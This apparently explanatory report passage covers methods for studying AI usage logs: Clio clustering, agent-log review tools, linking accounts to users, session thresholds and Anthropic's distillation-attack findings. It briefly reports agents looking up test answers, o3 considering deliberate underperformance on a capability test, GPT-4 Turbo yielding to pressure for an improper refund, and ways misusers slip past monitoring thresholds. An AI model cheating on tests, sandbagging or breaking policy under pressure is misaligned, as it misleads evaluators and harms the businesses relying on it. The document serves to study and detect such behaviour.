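Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes three groups that each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A Stanford laboratory found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of conversations. An Oxford group is studying how people's feelings relate to Claude's behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time coding agents save. According to its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic now samples conversations every day for its own research on the economy, so it can study usage by the day and the hour.

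The outside groups are using Claude to judge things that are harder to identify than a conversation's topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to topics, and that nobody validated judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' emotions at the time. METR relies on Claude's estimates of how long a task would take without AI, so it compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they correlated.

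The results also depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this on Claude data, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld one facet from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted the descriptions. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

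### Reading the logs of agents

Researchers who test agents can usually check the logs directly. Several tools now help them search and summarise long logs, including Docent from the research organisation Transluce, Inspect Scout from Meridian Labs and Revealer from Apollo Research. In Docent, a researcher can write a rubric, a plain-language description of what counts as a certain behaviour, and a model applies it to each log.

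*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, used Docent in this way. It found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the test's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. The researchers also found that one agent supplied with a customer-service test had real test questions among the examples in its prompt. They discovered this only after they had finished running the agent, and dropped it from the analysis. They checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which is a good way to find out how many flags are correct, but not how many cases the tool missed.

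Kirgis and colleagues used Docent in their study of τ-Bench Airline. Of the 25 tasks they found to be faulty, nine had an official answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. They then examined 13 sound tasks in which the customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar scores for completing tasks reliably. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but an airline that compared only those scores would not have known that GPT-4 Turbo was much easier to talk into an improper refund.

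Some behaviour never affects the score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities and then answered honestly. It would get the same score as a model that had never considered doing badly on purpose.

In the exploratory part of this work, Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs and sorted the problems they noticed into themes. Two themes matched established ideas in measurement theory, namely whether a score reflects ability and whether that ability carries over to real use. A third, unsafe behaviour hidden behind a good score, fit neither idea, so they made it a separate category.

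For routine use, however, they want analysts to move away from open-ended questions such as "did the agent cheat?" They recommend choosing a target first, refining a rubric by reading example logs, and then having people check the resulting labels on logs not used to write the rubric, a last step that is close to testing a hypothesis.

Critics can object that a model judging logs may be as unreliable as the agent that produced them, so its judgments would also need checking. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is persuasive if the judge is looking for a deleted database, but less so if the analyst asks what went wrong in general, because the judge then has no specific behaviour to look for.

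### Choices that come before the patterns

Analysts using Clio make several choices before they see any clusters, starting with the facet question, which determines what Claude summarises about each conversation. Conversations about tax will be grouped together if Claude summarises the topic, but may be spread across many clusters if it summarises the user's prompting style. An analyst who asks only about topics is unlikely to notice a manipulative style that people use on every topic.

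A question can also produce the pattern it asks about. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running, and might conclude that somebody who wants book recommendations dislikes it, since they seem to prefer sitting down. If the question is what Claude did wrong, Claude will find some fault, however small, in every conversation. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to select the relevant conversations first with a separate classifier.

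The naming step also introduces bias, because Clio's prompts instruct Claude to slightly prefer cluster names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps safety staff find such behaviour, but it can also give harmless conversations alarming labels. Anthropic mentions legal guidance that was labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is.

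The sampling method affects how common a pattern appears. Tamkin and colleagues picked conversations at random for some analyses. For others, they picked Claude's replies at random and took the conversation each reply came from, which gives long conversations more weight. Suppose 900 conversations have one reply each and 100 have 20 each. The long conversations are 10% of the total but contain 2,000 of the 2,900 replies, or 69%, so a small sample drawn by reply would consist mostly of long conversations. If misuse is more common in long conversations, it will look more common in that sample than it is across all conversations.

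Clio also treats each conversation as one unit and assigns it to a single cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. If someone asks for a recipe and then for help following an ex-partner in the same conversation, it might be counted under cooking. The spam network was visible because its conversations were so alike, but someone who splits a harmful project into five dissimilar conversations could appear in five clusters, none of them suspicious.

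Even with the same question, sample and unit, two runs will produce different clusters. Claude may describe one activity in several ways, which splits it across clusters, and a small cluster may combine several activities. A difference in size between two clusters can therefore be noise. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open clusters to understand what each category contains.

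Clio can therefore find misuse without a hypothesis about what it is, but only if the misuse consists of many conversations that have similar answers to the question the analyst chose.

### Behaviour by a few users

Of these choices, the minimum cluster size matters most for safety. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes an attack on Clio's privacy protections, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 chats. Requiring a minimum number of accounts can remove much larger clusters. If 4,000 conversations about making a pathogen more infectious came from eight accounts, a minimum of 20 accounts would hide all of them. Sampling makes the problem worse. If 3,000 of 100 million conversations were on this topic, a sample of one million would contain about 30, which is below a minimum of 50 chats however many people were involved.

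Anthropic addresses this by switching off the minimums for safety work. In those runs, Clio also skips the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. When a research run reveals violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety team.

Outside researchers see only what meets the minimums, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially for future studies. The reason is privacy, because testers were able to link one cluster to a popular open-source project. But a higher minimum will make the tool less useful to outsiders checking for dangerous behaviour by a handful of people.

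Switching off the minimums does little to help find a single case. The algorithm puts a lone request for help with a poisoning into the nearest cluster. If that cluster has 500 conversations, the request has a one in ten chance of being among the 50 summaries that Claude reads before naming the cluster, and even then it is only one of 50. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single instance of extreme misuse and cannot prove that something is absent.

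The concern ratings do not have this weakness, because Claude rates each conversation separately. Authorised staff could in principle ignore the clusters and list every conversation rated 5, and they would probably find an explicit threat that way. They would be much less likely to find a harmless-looking question that is worrying only because of what the same person asked from another account a week earlier.

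## Deciding which events belong to the same user

Linking means deciding that separate events, accounts or sessions belong to the same user. A developer has to link two accounts before it can connect the questions that one person asked from them. Linking can go wrong by counting one person as several users (a split) or several people as one user (a merge). For example, an analyst who treats Anna and Ben's shared account as a single user has made a merge.

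### A limit of ten flagged requests

Suppose a developer reviews every account that sends 10 or more flagged requests in a month. If one operator runs 100 accounts and sends nine flagged requests from each that month, the developer reviews none of them. Once an analyst links the accounts and counts them as one user, that user has 900 flagged requests, 90 times the threshold for review.

Lowering the limit would not help much. If the classifier flags 1% of innocent requests, an innocent customer who sends 900 requests a month will get about nine flags, as many as each of the operator's accounts. The operator could also stay under a limit of five by using 225 accounts instead of 100.

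Merging several people into one user causes the opposite problem. If the developer treats everyone behind one network address as one user, 100 office workers who each have one mistaken flag become a single user with 100 flags, and the developer may block the whole office.

Partial linking is much more useful for stopping misuse than for estimating how many people misuse a model. An analyst who connects only 60 of the operator's 100 accounts finds 540 flagged requests, which is more than enough to act on. But the analyst would count 41 operators instead of one, because the other 40 accounts would each look like a separate operator.

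### Evidence that two events share a user

A shared account is the simplest evidence that events belong to the same user, and developers can combine it with other evidence. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied users of Microsoft Bing Copilot, whom Microsoft identified using a combination of logins and cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later.

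Many websites have visitors who never log in. In *Web Robot Detection in Academic Publishing*, Lagopoulos, Tsoumakas and Papadopoulos (2017) counted each combination of network address and browser description in a month of a publisher's website logs as one user. They accepted only a login as proof that a visitor was human, because a robot can copy a normal browser description.

Payment details can connect accounts that use different names and addresses. Behaviour, such as the sites people visit or how they phrase their prompts, can connect events that have no identifier in common, and where software records keystrokes, typing rhythm can do the same. Each kind of evidence can produce both errors:

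| Evidence | Splits a person who | Merges people who |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Opens several accounts | Share a login |
| Cookie | Clears cookies or changes device | Share a browser |
| Network address and browser description | Changes network or updates the browser | Use one office network and the same browser version |
| Payment details | Pays with several cards | Use a company card |
| Behaviour | Changes habits | Have similar habits |

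An analyst can combine several weak pieces of evidence by multiplying odds. For each piece, the calculation is:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | same user) / P(evidence | different users)

Suppose the odds that two randomly chosen accounts have the same operator are 1 to a million. The two accounts share a network address, which is true of 40% of pairs with the same operator and one in 100,000 other pairs. A shared address is therefore 40,000 times as likely if the accounts have the same operator, but this raises the odds to only 1 to 25. If the accounts also send their requests in step with each other, which is true of 30% of pairs with the same operator and 0.1% of others, the odds rise by another factor of 300, to 12 to 1.

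This multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two colleagues in one office share a network address and tend to work at the same times, so an analyst who treated address and timing as independent would count much of the same evidence twice.

Links also spread from account to account. If A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, a simple rule puts all three under one user even if A and C have nothing in common. One mistaken link could join the operator's 100 accounts to those of 5,000 students on a university network. It is safer to store each link with its evidence and leave the original account field unchanged, so an analyst can later remove a bad link.

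### Two chat datasets without accounts

WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is the public dataset on which outside groups practised before using Anthropic's data. Its conversations come from two free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models. Users had to agree to share their chats but did not need an account. The researchers recorded the text together with each user's network address and request headers, which include the browser version and accepted languages.

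The researchers had to reconstruct even the conversations, because their software recorded each turn separately. Each of the 2,713,695 turns contained a user's request, the conversation up to that point and the chatbot's reply. The researchers joined turns by matching the earlier text, the addresses and the headers. Some users' addresses changed mid-conversation, probably because their internet connection changed, so the researchers relaxed the address requirement where necessary. Headers rarely changed, since they usually depend on the device. The matching produced 1,054,528 conversations.

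Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of users by counting unique network addresses, which gave 204,736. Someone whose address changed during a chat could therefore be counted as two users in a single conversation.

The estimate also affects WildChat's safety figures. Zhao and colleagues counted how often people used seven popular jailbreaking prompts. "Narotica" appeared 3,903 times from 211 users, or about 18 times per user, and "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times from 531 users, or about four times per user. Narotica's true average would be higher if its users often changed IP address, because some would be counted more than once, and lower if many of them shared networks, because several would be counted as one.

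*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines users the same way for a million conversations from the researchers' Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. Neither required registration, so the paper counts 210,479 unique addresses as users. The published data include only a conversation identifier, the model's name, the text, the language and moderation results for each conversation. Outsiders can see that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5%, but not how many people those conversations came from. Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some conversations in batches, because certain clusters contained many prompts built from the same template.

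WildChat's published data include a hash of each IP address, so later researchers can choose their own rules for grouping conversations by user. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots develops, relies on WildChat and criticises LMSYS-Chat-1M for its limited metadata.

Hicke and Tomlinson used a larger version, WildChat-4.8M, and tried to remove shared networks by dropping every hashed address with more than three countries, states or languages, or more than 161 conversations. The 3,099 addresses they dropped were fewer than 0.2% of all addresses but had about a fifth of all conversations (677,000).

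The filter should reduce merges, but it can also remove real individuals. The data cover almost 29 months, so one person who started a conversation every five days from the same address would exceed the limit. An analyst looking for misuse could lose the most persistent users this way.

The filter does not correct for splits. The remaining 1.83 million addresses had an average of 1.4 conversations each. Either most people came only once or twice, or their addresses kept changing. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that prompts with identical templates drove large spikes in the number of addresses. A few operators with many addresses or many people running similar programs could have caused these spikes. To avoid most of this traffic, they limited their main analysis to conversations from before September 2024.

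Copilot users who were active on more days also had more conversations per day and sent more messages in each. In WildChat, people active on one day differed from those active on two or more, but there was no clear trend beyond that. Hicke and Tomlinson think the hashed addresses may partly explain the difference between the datasets. WildChat also has few very active users and an unusual audience, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the way they identified users.

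### Recognising people by their browsing

Behaviour can help identify a user even without a network address. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (September 2026), Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues tested whether a short burst of browsing is enough to identify a person. They used a public dataset of about nine million website visits from October 2018. Each visit had a user code, a time and a domain, which is the website's name without the specific page.

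The researchers started a new session after two seconds of inactivity. They kept the first 50 sessions from each user and dropped users with fewer than two, which left 103,314 sessions from 2,140 users. For each session they calculated features such as the number of visits, the time of day and the kinds of website. They trained several models on 80% of the sessions, then used them to predict which user produced each of the rest.

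Random guessing would be right about 0.05% of the time. A linear model got 30.5% right, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) 84.8%, and a neural network 89.8%.

A two-second gap suited this task, though it would be a strange choice for counting visits to a website. Elsaghbini and colleagues tried gaps from one second to 30 minutes in preliminary runs and fixed the choice before training the models. They chose 30 seconds for predicting the next website from the same events. But a two-second burst may consist of one page and the other resources it loads, so the models may partly be relying on how pages load instead of what people choose to visit.

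The 89.8% is also an upper bound, as Elsaghbini and colleagues acknowledge, because they divided the sessions at random, so a model could train on one session and be tested on another from moments later. With a 30-second gap between sessions, the data contained 2.2 million sessions, or about 33 per user per day. A two-second gap gives at least as many, so the first 50 sessions of a user with average activity cover at most about a day and a half. Recognising someone within that time is much easier than recognising them a month later on a new account.

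Some of the features would not help an investigator. They include demographic details that stay the same for each user, and comparisons between a session and the same user's previous one, which an investigator can make only after working out whose session it is. The models also chose from a list of 2,140 known users, whereas a developer has to consider that an account may belong to somebody new.

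The study is good evidence that short browsing records can reveal identity, but it only weakly supports the idea that a developer could link accounts by behaviour alone. Chat logs may also show habits that help identify users. Hicke and Tomlinson cite research on WildChat that found people's opening messages became more similar over time, though that research also treated each hashed address as one user.

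### The people behind an API account

A company such as the earlier travel app can attach a code to each API request so that the model's developer can tell the company's users apart. OpenAI calls this code a safety identifier and recommends it but does not require it. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, companies should create the code by hashing a username or email address, so that OpenAI does not receive the original. For visitors who have not logged in, a company can send a session identifier instead, so someone who visits ten times may count as ten users.

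Safety identifiers do not carry over between APIs or sessions, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. A company must send the same identifier with a person's text requests, image requests and voice sessions for OpenAI to link them to that person. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policies, it can block the identifier, but it relies on the company to stop that person from opening a new account. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so if a company mistakenly gives two customers the same one, a violation by one could permanently block the other.

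Companies have a strong reason to send the codes anyway. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an entire organisation may temporarily lose access because of suspicious activity if it has no identifiers for individual users. If it has them, OpenAI may suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings.

Comparing older and newer logs is harder because the field that identifies users has changed. OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* explains that the safety identifier replaces an older parameter called "user", so an analyst who looks only at the newer field would miss identifiers in older requests.

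Anthropic has a similar optional field for a code that contains no name, email address or phone number. It is also testing more detailed records called *User Profiles*, which let a platform register its customers and identify the relevant one in each request. Anthropic does not verify the details the platform supplies.

According to Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, a profile can represent an individual user or a company that the platform resells access to. This distinction would help an analyst avoid counting a company as a person. The platform can add a country, a hashed email address and the date the customer joined. But an older version of the format does not require the platform's own customer number to be unique, so one customer could have two profiles.

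Requests may also pass through an intermediary. Vercel runs a gateway that forwards requests to several developers. According to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, OpenAI and Meta receive the code as a safety identifier, and Anthropic receives it in its own user field. OpenRouter, another intermediary, gives all requests without an end-user code the same account-level identity, according to its *User tracking*. If an app leaves out the code, the developer may therefore block all of the app's customers for one person's behaviour.

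These fields are useful only if the company fills them in carefully and honestly. A dishonest company could attach a new code to each of its 900 flagged requests, which would then appear to come from 900 people.

### Accounts that Anthropic linked afterwards

In February, Anthropic accused the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its abilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Training a model on the answers of a stronger one is called distillation. It has legitimate uses, but Anthropic considers these campaigns a violation of its terms and regional restrictions.

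The totals are consistent. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, for a total of at least 16.55 million. The average is about 690 exchanges per account, which would not necessarily look suspicious for a business customer. But usage varied a lot between accounts. Moonshot used "hundreds" of them, so its average must have been at least 3,400. Anthropic does not give the number of accounts for DeepSeek or MiniMax, so readers cannot calculate their averages.

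Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence to link the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other AI companies had also seen some of the same activity.

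The prompts could look ordinary. One of Anthropic's examples asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. That prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If Anthropic had kept only the prompts and account numbers, it could have noticed that the prompts were similar but would have had far less evidence about who was responsible.

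Resellers make it harder to tell which requests come from the same user. Anthropic describes one proxy network, a service that resells access through accounts it controls, that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A laboratory's requests through such a network would be spread across many accounts, and each account could also contain other people's requests. Anthropic does not say whether these accounts are among the 24,000, or how it separated the unrelated requests from the 16 million exchanges.

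Linking accounts to one another is also easier than proving which company controlled them. Anthropic has "high confidence" in its attributions, and the payments, metadata and timing together make coordination plausible. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its announcement includes neither an error rate nor the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the figures largely on trust.

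### Better links make people easier to identify

Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. A developer could use the same methods to identify a journalist or a patient who had opened an account under a false name.

Public datasets carry a similar risk. Zhao and colleagues tried to remove names, phone numbers and email addresses from WildChat, but they acknowledge that researchers could use the hashed IP addresses and headers to link a person's conversations. In *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring the dataset, anyone can click a hashed IP address to see only the conversations from that address. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study that uses WildChat, warns that some users still shared personal and sensitive information.

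One conversation might mention an unusual job, another a small town and a third an illness. Thousands of people could fit any one of these details, but only one person may fit all three. Reporters similarly identified a woman from her queries in search logs that AOL released in 2006.

Making the data less precise can reduce this risk. Elsaghbini and colleagues suggest rounding times, grouping websites into categories and removing rare domains, although they did not test how well this works. Investigators would also lose these details. For example, a log that recorded only the date might not have shown the coordinated timing of DeepSeek's accounts.

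Hashing email addresses creates a similar conflict. If a travel app and a health app hash addresses in the same way, a customer of both will have the same code in each. The model's developer could then connect the customer's holiday plans with their medical questions. If each app used its own secret key, the codes would differ and the developer could not use them to link the two. But someone the developer had blocked in one app could carry on in the other without being recognised.

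## Dividing activity into sessions by time and by task

After deciding which events belong to one user, an analyst has to decide where one session ends and another begins. Few logs contain clear session boundaries, because people rarely log out of a chatbot and often leave it open for days. Analysts have to infer these boundaries from the time between events, what the events are about, or both.

### Where the 30-minute rule came from

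The usual threshold of 30 minutes goes back to *Characterizing Browsing Strategies in the World-Wide Web* (Catledge and Pitkow, 1995). For three weeks from 3 August 1994, the researchers recorded what 107 people at the Georgia Institute of Technology did in XMosaic, an early web browser. Many left the browser running without touching it, so the researchers measured the gaps between consecutive events, which averaged 9.3 minutes. They started a new session after any gap longer than 25.5 minutes, which gave 9.4 sessions per person, or about one every other day.

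Halfaker and colleagues explain the 25.5 minutes as the mean plus 1.5 standard deviations, which would make the standard deviation 10.8 minutes. But the original wording could also mean that 1.5 standard deviations alone came to 25.5 minutes, and adding the mean would then give 34.8 minutes.

The mean gap of 9.3 minutes is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The log had about 43,000 events, or 400 per person. At that average, one person's events would cover about two and a half days, yet people used the browser every other day for three weeks. Catledge and Pitkow probably left out some long gaps, such as those between closing the browser and opening it again, but they do not explain this.

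Later researchers rounded the figure up and continued to use it. *Summary of WWW characterizations*, a review of early web studies, credits the Georgia study with providing the empirical basis for 25-minute timeouts. According to Google's *[GA4] Session*, Google Analytics still ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity by default, and website owners can raise the limit to 7 hours and 55 minutes.

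The rule takes only a few lines to program:

1. Sort the events by user, then by time.
2. Open a session at each user's first event.
3. For each later event, calculate the gap since the user's previous event. If the gap is longer than the threshold, open a new session. Otherwise, add the event to the current session.

Ramya, Shreedhara and Kavitha (2011), in *Preprocessing*, applied a version of this to NASA's web logs from 1995. One visitor read pages about a shuttle countdown until 23:30:18 on 20 July and came back at 01:58:47. That gap of almost two and a half hours splits the activity into two sessions under a 30-minute threshold, but not under a three-hour one. The method also checks which page the visitor came from, and starts a new session if that page is not in any of the visitor's earlier sessions.

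Because the rule depends only on the gaps between messages, a session has no maximum length. Someone who sends a message every 29 minutes from nine to five has one eight-hour session, while someone who sends one every 31 minutes has 16 sessions of one message each.

### Finding the threshold in the gaps

Gaps between a user's actions range from a second to several months, and a few long ones can dominate the mean. To avoid this, Halfaker and colleagues measure each gap in seconds and take its base-2 logarithm. Each increase of 1 on this scale doubles the gap. A minute is about 5.9, an hour 11.8 and a day 16.4.

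Halfaker and colleagues then plot all the gaps as a histogram. Most of their datasets have two humps, one around a minute and one around a day, with a valley at about an hour. They interpret the first hump as pauses during use and the second as time away. They also check the histograms for oddities. The histogram for views of Wikipedia's mobile site had a spike at exactly 18 minutes, which came from a few users who were probably automated, so the researchers removed those users.

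The next step is to describe the humps with a mixture of two normal distributions:

f(x) = λ₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + λ₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂)

Here x is the logarithm of a gap, and each hump has a centre μ, a standard deviation σ and a share λ of all the gaps. The expectation maximisation algorithm estimates these values by calculating how likely each gap is to belong to each hump, recalculating μ, σ and λ from those probabilities, and repeating both steps until the values settle. The researchers then check the curves against the histogram by eye, which they found more reliable than the statistical checks they tried.

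The threshold is the point between the humps where a gap is equally likely to belong to either, so that λ₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁) = λ₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂).

The AOL search logs are one of the clearest cases, with 36 million searches from about 657,000 users. The pauses during use have a centre of 6.7 (104 seconds), a standard deviation of 2.9 and a share of 0.70. The time away has a centre of 16.8 (about 32 hours), a standard deviation of 2.2 and a share of 0.30. After cancelling a constant that appears on both sides, the equation is:

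(0.70 / 2.9) · exp(−(x − 6.7)² / (2 · 2.9²)) = (0.30 / 2.2) · exp(−(x − 16.8)² / (2 · 2.2²))

The solution between the two centres is x ≈ 12.81, or about 120 minutes. Halfaker and colleagues report 115 minutes, presumably because they used unrounded values.

The same curves give the expected errors at any threshold. Of every 10,000 gaps, 3,000 are breaks between sessions according to the model:

| Threshold | Pauses mistaken for breaks | Breaks missed | Breaks counted | Gaps misclassified |
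|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 546 | 10 | 3,536 | 5.6% |
| 60 minutes | 272 | 35 | 3,237 | 3.1% |
| 120 minutes | 123 | 105 | 3,018 | 2.3% |

A 30-minute threshold misclassifies more than twice as many gaps as a 120-minute one. Nearly all its mistakes are gaps wrongly counted as breaks, so it counts 18% too many breaks. At 120 minutes, these mistakes are almost balanced by missed breaks, and the count is less than 1% too high. That is accurate enough for an analyst who only wants to know how many sessions there were, but the mistakes still matter to one who wants to know whether two particular messages belong to the same session.

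These error rates depend on the model being accurate, because nobody labelled the AOL gaps as pauses or breaks for this calculation. Someone who came back after 20 minutes for a different reason would count as having paused. *Identification of User Sessions with Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* (2006) compared its results with human judgments, also on AOL logs, and reports 98% accuracy in finding session boundaries. Its method sets a separate cutoff for each person based on the bursts in their activity, and does not need the text of the searches.

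### How well one hour works elsewhere

Halfaker and colleagues calculated thresholds for 12 datasets. Half were above an hour and half below. The lowest was 14 minutes, for the time between games of League of Legends, and the highest was 335 minutes, for questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. They recommend one hour as a rule of thumb for most kinds of activity.

The two extremes are weaker evidence against this rule than they seem. The League of Legends data measure the time from the end of one game to the start of the next, and players usually wait about five minutes for opponents, so the software partly determines the gaps. For Stack Overflow, the fitting algorithm did not converge and the histogram had no clear valley. People may rarely post more than one question in a sitting, in which case there are no multi-question sessions to find and the 335-minute figure means little.

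Some of the low thresholds come from short records. Wikipedia's readers had thresholds of 29 minutes in the app, 46 on the desktop site and 50 on the mobile site, based on one month of data. A month of data cannot include a gap of six weeks, so the hump for time away shifts toward shorter gaps, which lowers the threshold. An AI developer that deletes its logs after 30 days could easily set its threshold too low for the same reason.

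Some data have more than two humps. Edits to Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap have an extra hump at around two and a half months, which Halfaker and colleagues attribute to breaks for events such as a wedding or a new job. Film ratings on MovieLens have one at around 15 seconds, probably because users can rate several films from one list. Researchers who study typing use even shorter pause thresholds.

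Mehrzadi and Feitelson (2012), in *On extracting session data from activity logs*, object to using one threshold for all users because it is likely to misidentify long sessions. In the AOL figures, a 30-minute threshold gives each pause within a session a 7.8% chance of being mistaken for a break between sessions. If the pauses are independent, a session with 20 of them has only about a 20% chance of not being split. With a 120-minute threshold, the chance is about 70%. A threshold that classifies most gaps correctly can therefore still split many of the longest sessions, which is a serious problem if a safety team wants to study those sessions.

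Mehrzadi and Feitelson suggest using a separate threshold for each person instead. Halfaker and colleagues reply that earlier researchers missed the valley because they did not look for it on a logarithmic scale. The valley is clear in the AOL data, but a valley in everyone's combined gaps does not prove that each person has one in the same place.

Researchers can also set the threshold by percentile. *OPeRA* (2025), a dataset of people's online shopping, uses 78 minutes because 99% of the gaps in the first week were shorter. This rule counts the longest 1% of that week's gaps as session breaks, regardless of what people were doing. The threshold also depends on how much the software records, since logging every scroll adds thousands of short gaps and lowers the 99th percentile. In the *OPeRA* data, 98% of gaps were under 4 minutes, so using the 98th percentile instead would cut the threshold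 from 78 minutes to about 4. The researchers had some independent support for their choice, because shoppers typically reached a purchase or left the site after 50 to 150 actions.

### Search tasks and time gaps

A person can switch tasks within seconds or return to a task days later. Jones and Klinkner (2008), in *Beyond the Session Timeout*, studied how well time gaps identify tasks in web search. They collected 8,226 queries, covering three days of searches from each of 312 Yahoo users. Annotators reviewed each person's searches, results and clicks, then grouped the queries by what the person seemed to want. A "goal" was a single need, such as finding one hiking trail, and a "mission" was a set of related goals, such as planning hikes around San Francisco. The annotators found 2,922 goals and 1,820 missions.

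In one example, a person made 10 queries about hiking and then, almost two hours later, seven about car repairs. A 30-minute threshold splits the 17 queries exactly where the mission changes. But the person switched goals 11 times, once within three seconds, and the threshold detects only one of those switches. While looking for car repairs, the person also went back and forth between body shops and batteries. Jones and Klinkner found such interleaving in 17% of missions. A 30-minute threshold would also split the 15% of goals that included a pause of at least 30 minutes.

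They scored each method by how often it correctly judged whether two neighbouring queries belonged to different tasks:

| Method | Goals | Missions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing that the task never changes | 54.2% | 70.9% |
| 30-minute threshold | 66.5% | 78.6% |
| Best time threshold | 71.2% | 78.6% |
| Similarity of spelling | 89.0% | 84.1% |
| Time, wording, search results and past query patterns | 93.0% | 90.8% |

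The last method was a logistic regression, which gives each clue a weight and turns the total into a probability. It used past query patterns because related searches, such as "new york hairdresser" and "tribeca salon", may have no words in common.

In Jones and Klinkner's results, a 30-minute threshold beats guessing for both goals and missions, so their claim that the original 25.5-minute threshold is no better than random at finding search tasks is too strong. However, about a quarter of the queries repeated the previous one. Without these, the threshold was right about goals 57.2% of the time, less than the 63.1% an analyst would get by always guessing that the goal had changed. For missions, it was right 73.8% of the time, against 59.9% for guessing. The study therefore shows that time is a poor guide to small tasks and a moderate guide to large ones. The researchers had not yet measured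 how often two annotators would agree, so it is unclear how close to perfect any method could get.

Halfaker and colleagues object that critics of time gaps treat tasks and sessions as the same thing. They do not dispute that time gaps are bad at finding tasks. An analyst needs to divide activity by time gaps to measure how long people use a chatbot without a break, but by task to find out whether someone whose request was refused tried again the next day.

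Researchers can also use time gaps to group sessions into a longer task. Bruun, Maistro and Lioma (2022), in *Learning Recommendations from User Actions in the Item-poor Insurance Domain*, did this for an insurer's website, where customers averaged about two sessions before buying. They assigned two sessions to the same task if the time between them was below a second threshold.

### Conversation threads in AI products

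Chatbots usually store messages in threads, which are conversations saved under one identifier. The user decides when to start a new thread. The identifier is useful, but a thread may not correspond to a single session or task. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found that most pauses within a conversation were short but some lasted several days. Some people keep one thread for everything they ask.

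In this invented example, one person sends five messages in two threads:

| Message | Time | Thread | One-hour session | Thread split after an hour | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix my login script | Mon 09:00 | A | 1 | 1 | Script |
| It still fails | Mon 09:05 | A | 1 | 1 | Script |
| Plan a birthday dinner | Mon 09:10 | B | 1 | 2 | Birthday |
| Suggest a birthday present | Mon 09:20 | A | 1 | 1 | Birthday |
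| The script fails again | Tue 09:00 | A | 2 | 3 | Script |

Grouping the messages by thread, by one-hour session or by task gives two groups each time, but the groups contain different messages. Only grouping by task connects Tuesday's complaint to Monday's answers and leaves out the birthday, so two analysts could report the same total and still disagree about whether the script ever worked.

In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used records of the web addresses that US households loaded on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025, but did not have the text of any prompt. They counted loads of the same ChatGPT conversation as one session unless more than an hour passed between them, as in the fifth column, and kept different conversations separate.

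Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. They acknowledge that the units differ, since one ChatGPT session can include many questions while a Google query is a single search. Grouping the Google queries into sessions would probably have raised the Google figure and widened the difference. The mismatch therefore doesn't undermine their conclusion that ChatGPT sends people to other websites less often, but it makes the size of the difference hard to interpret.

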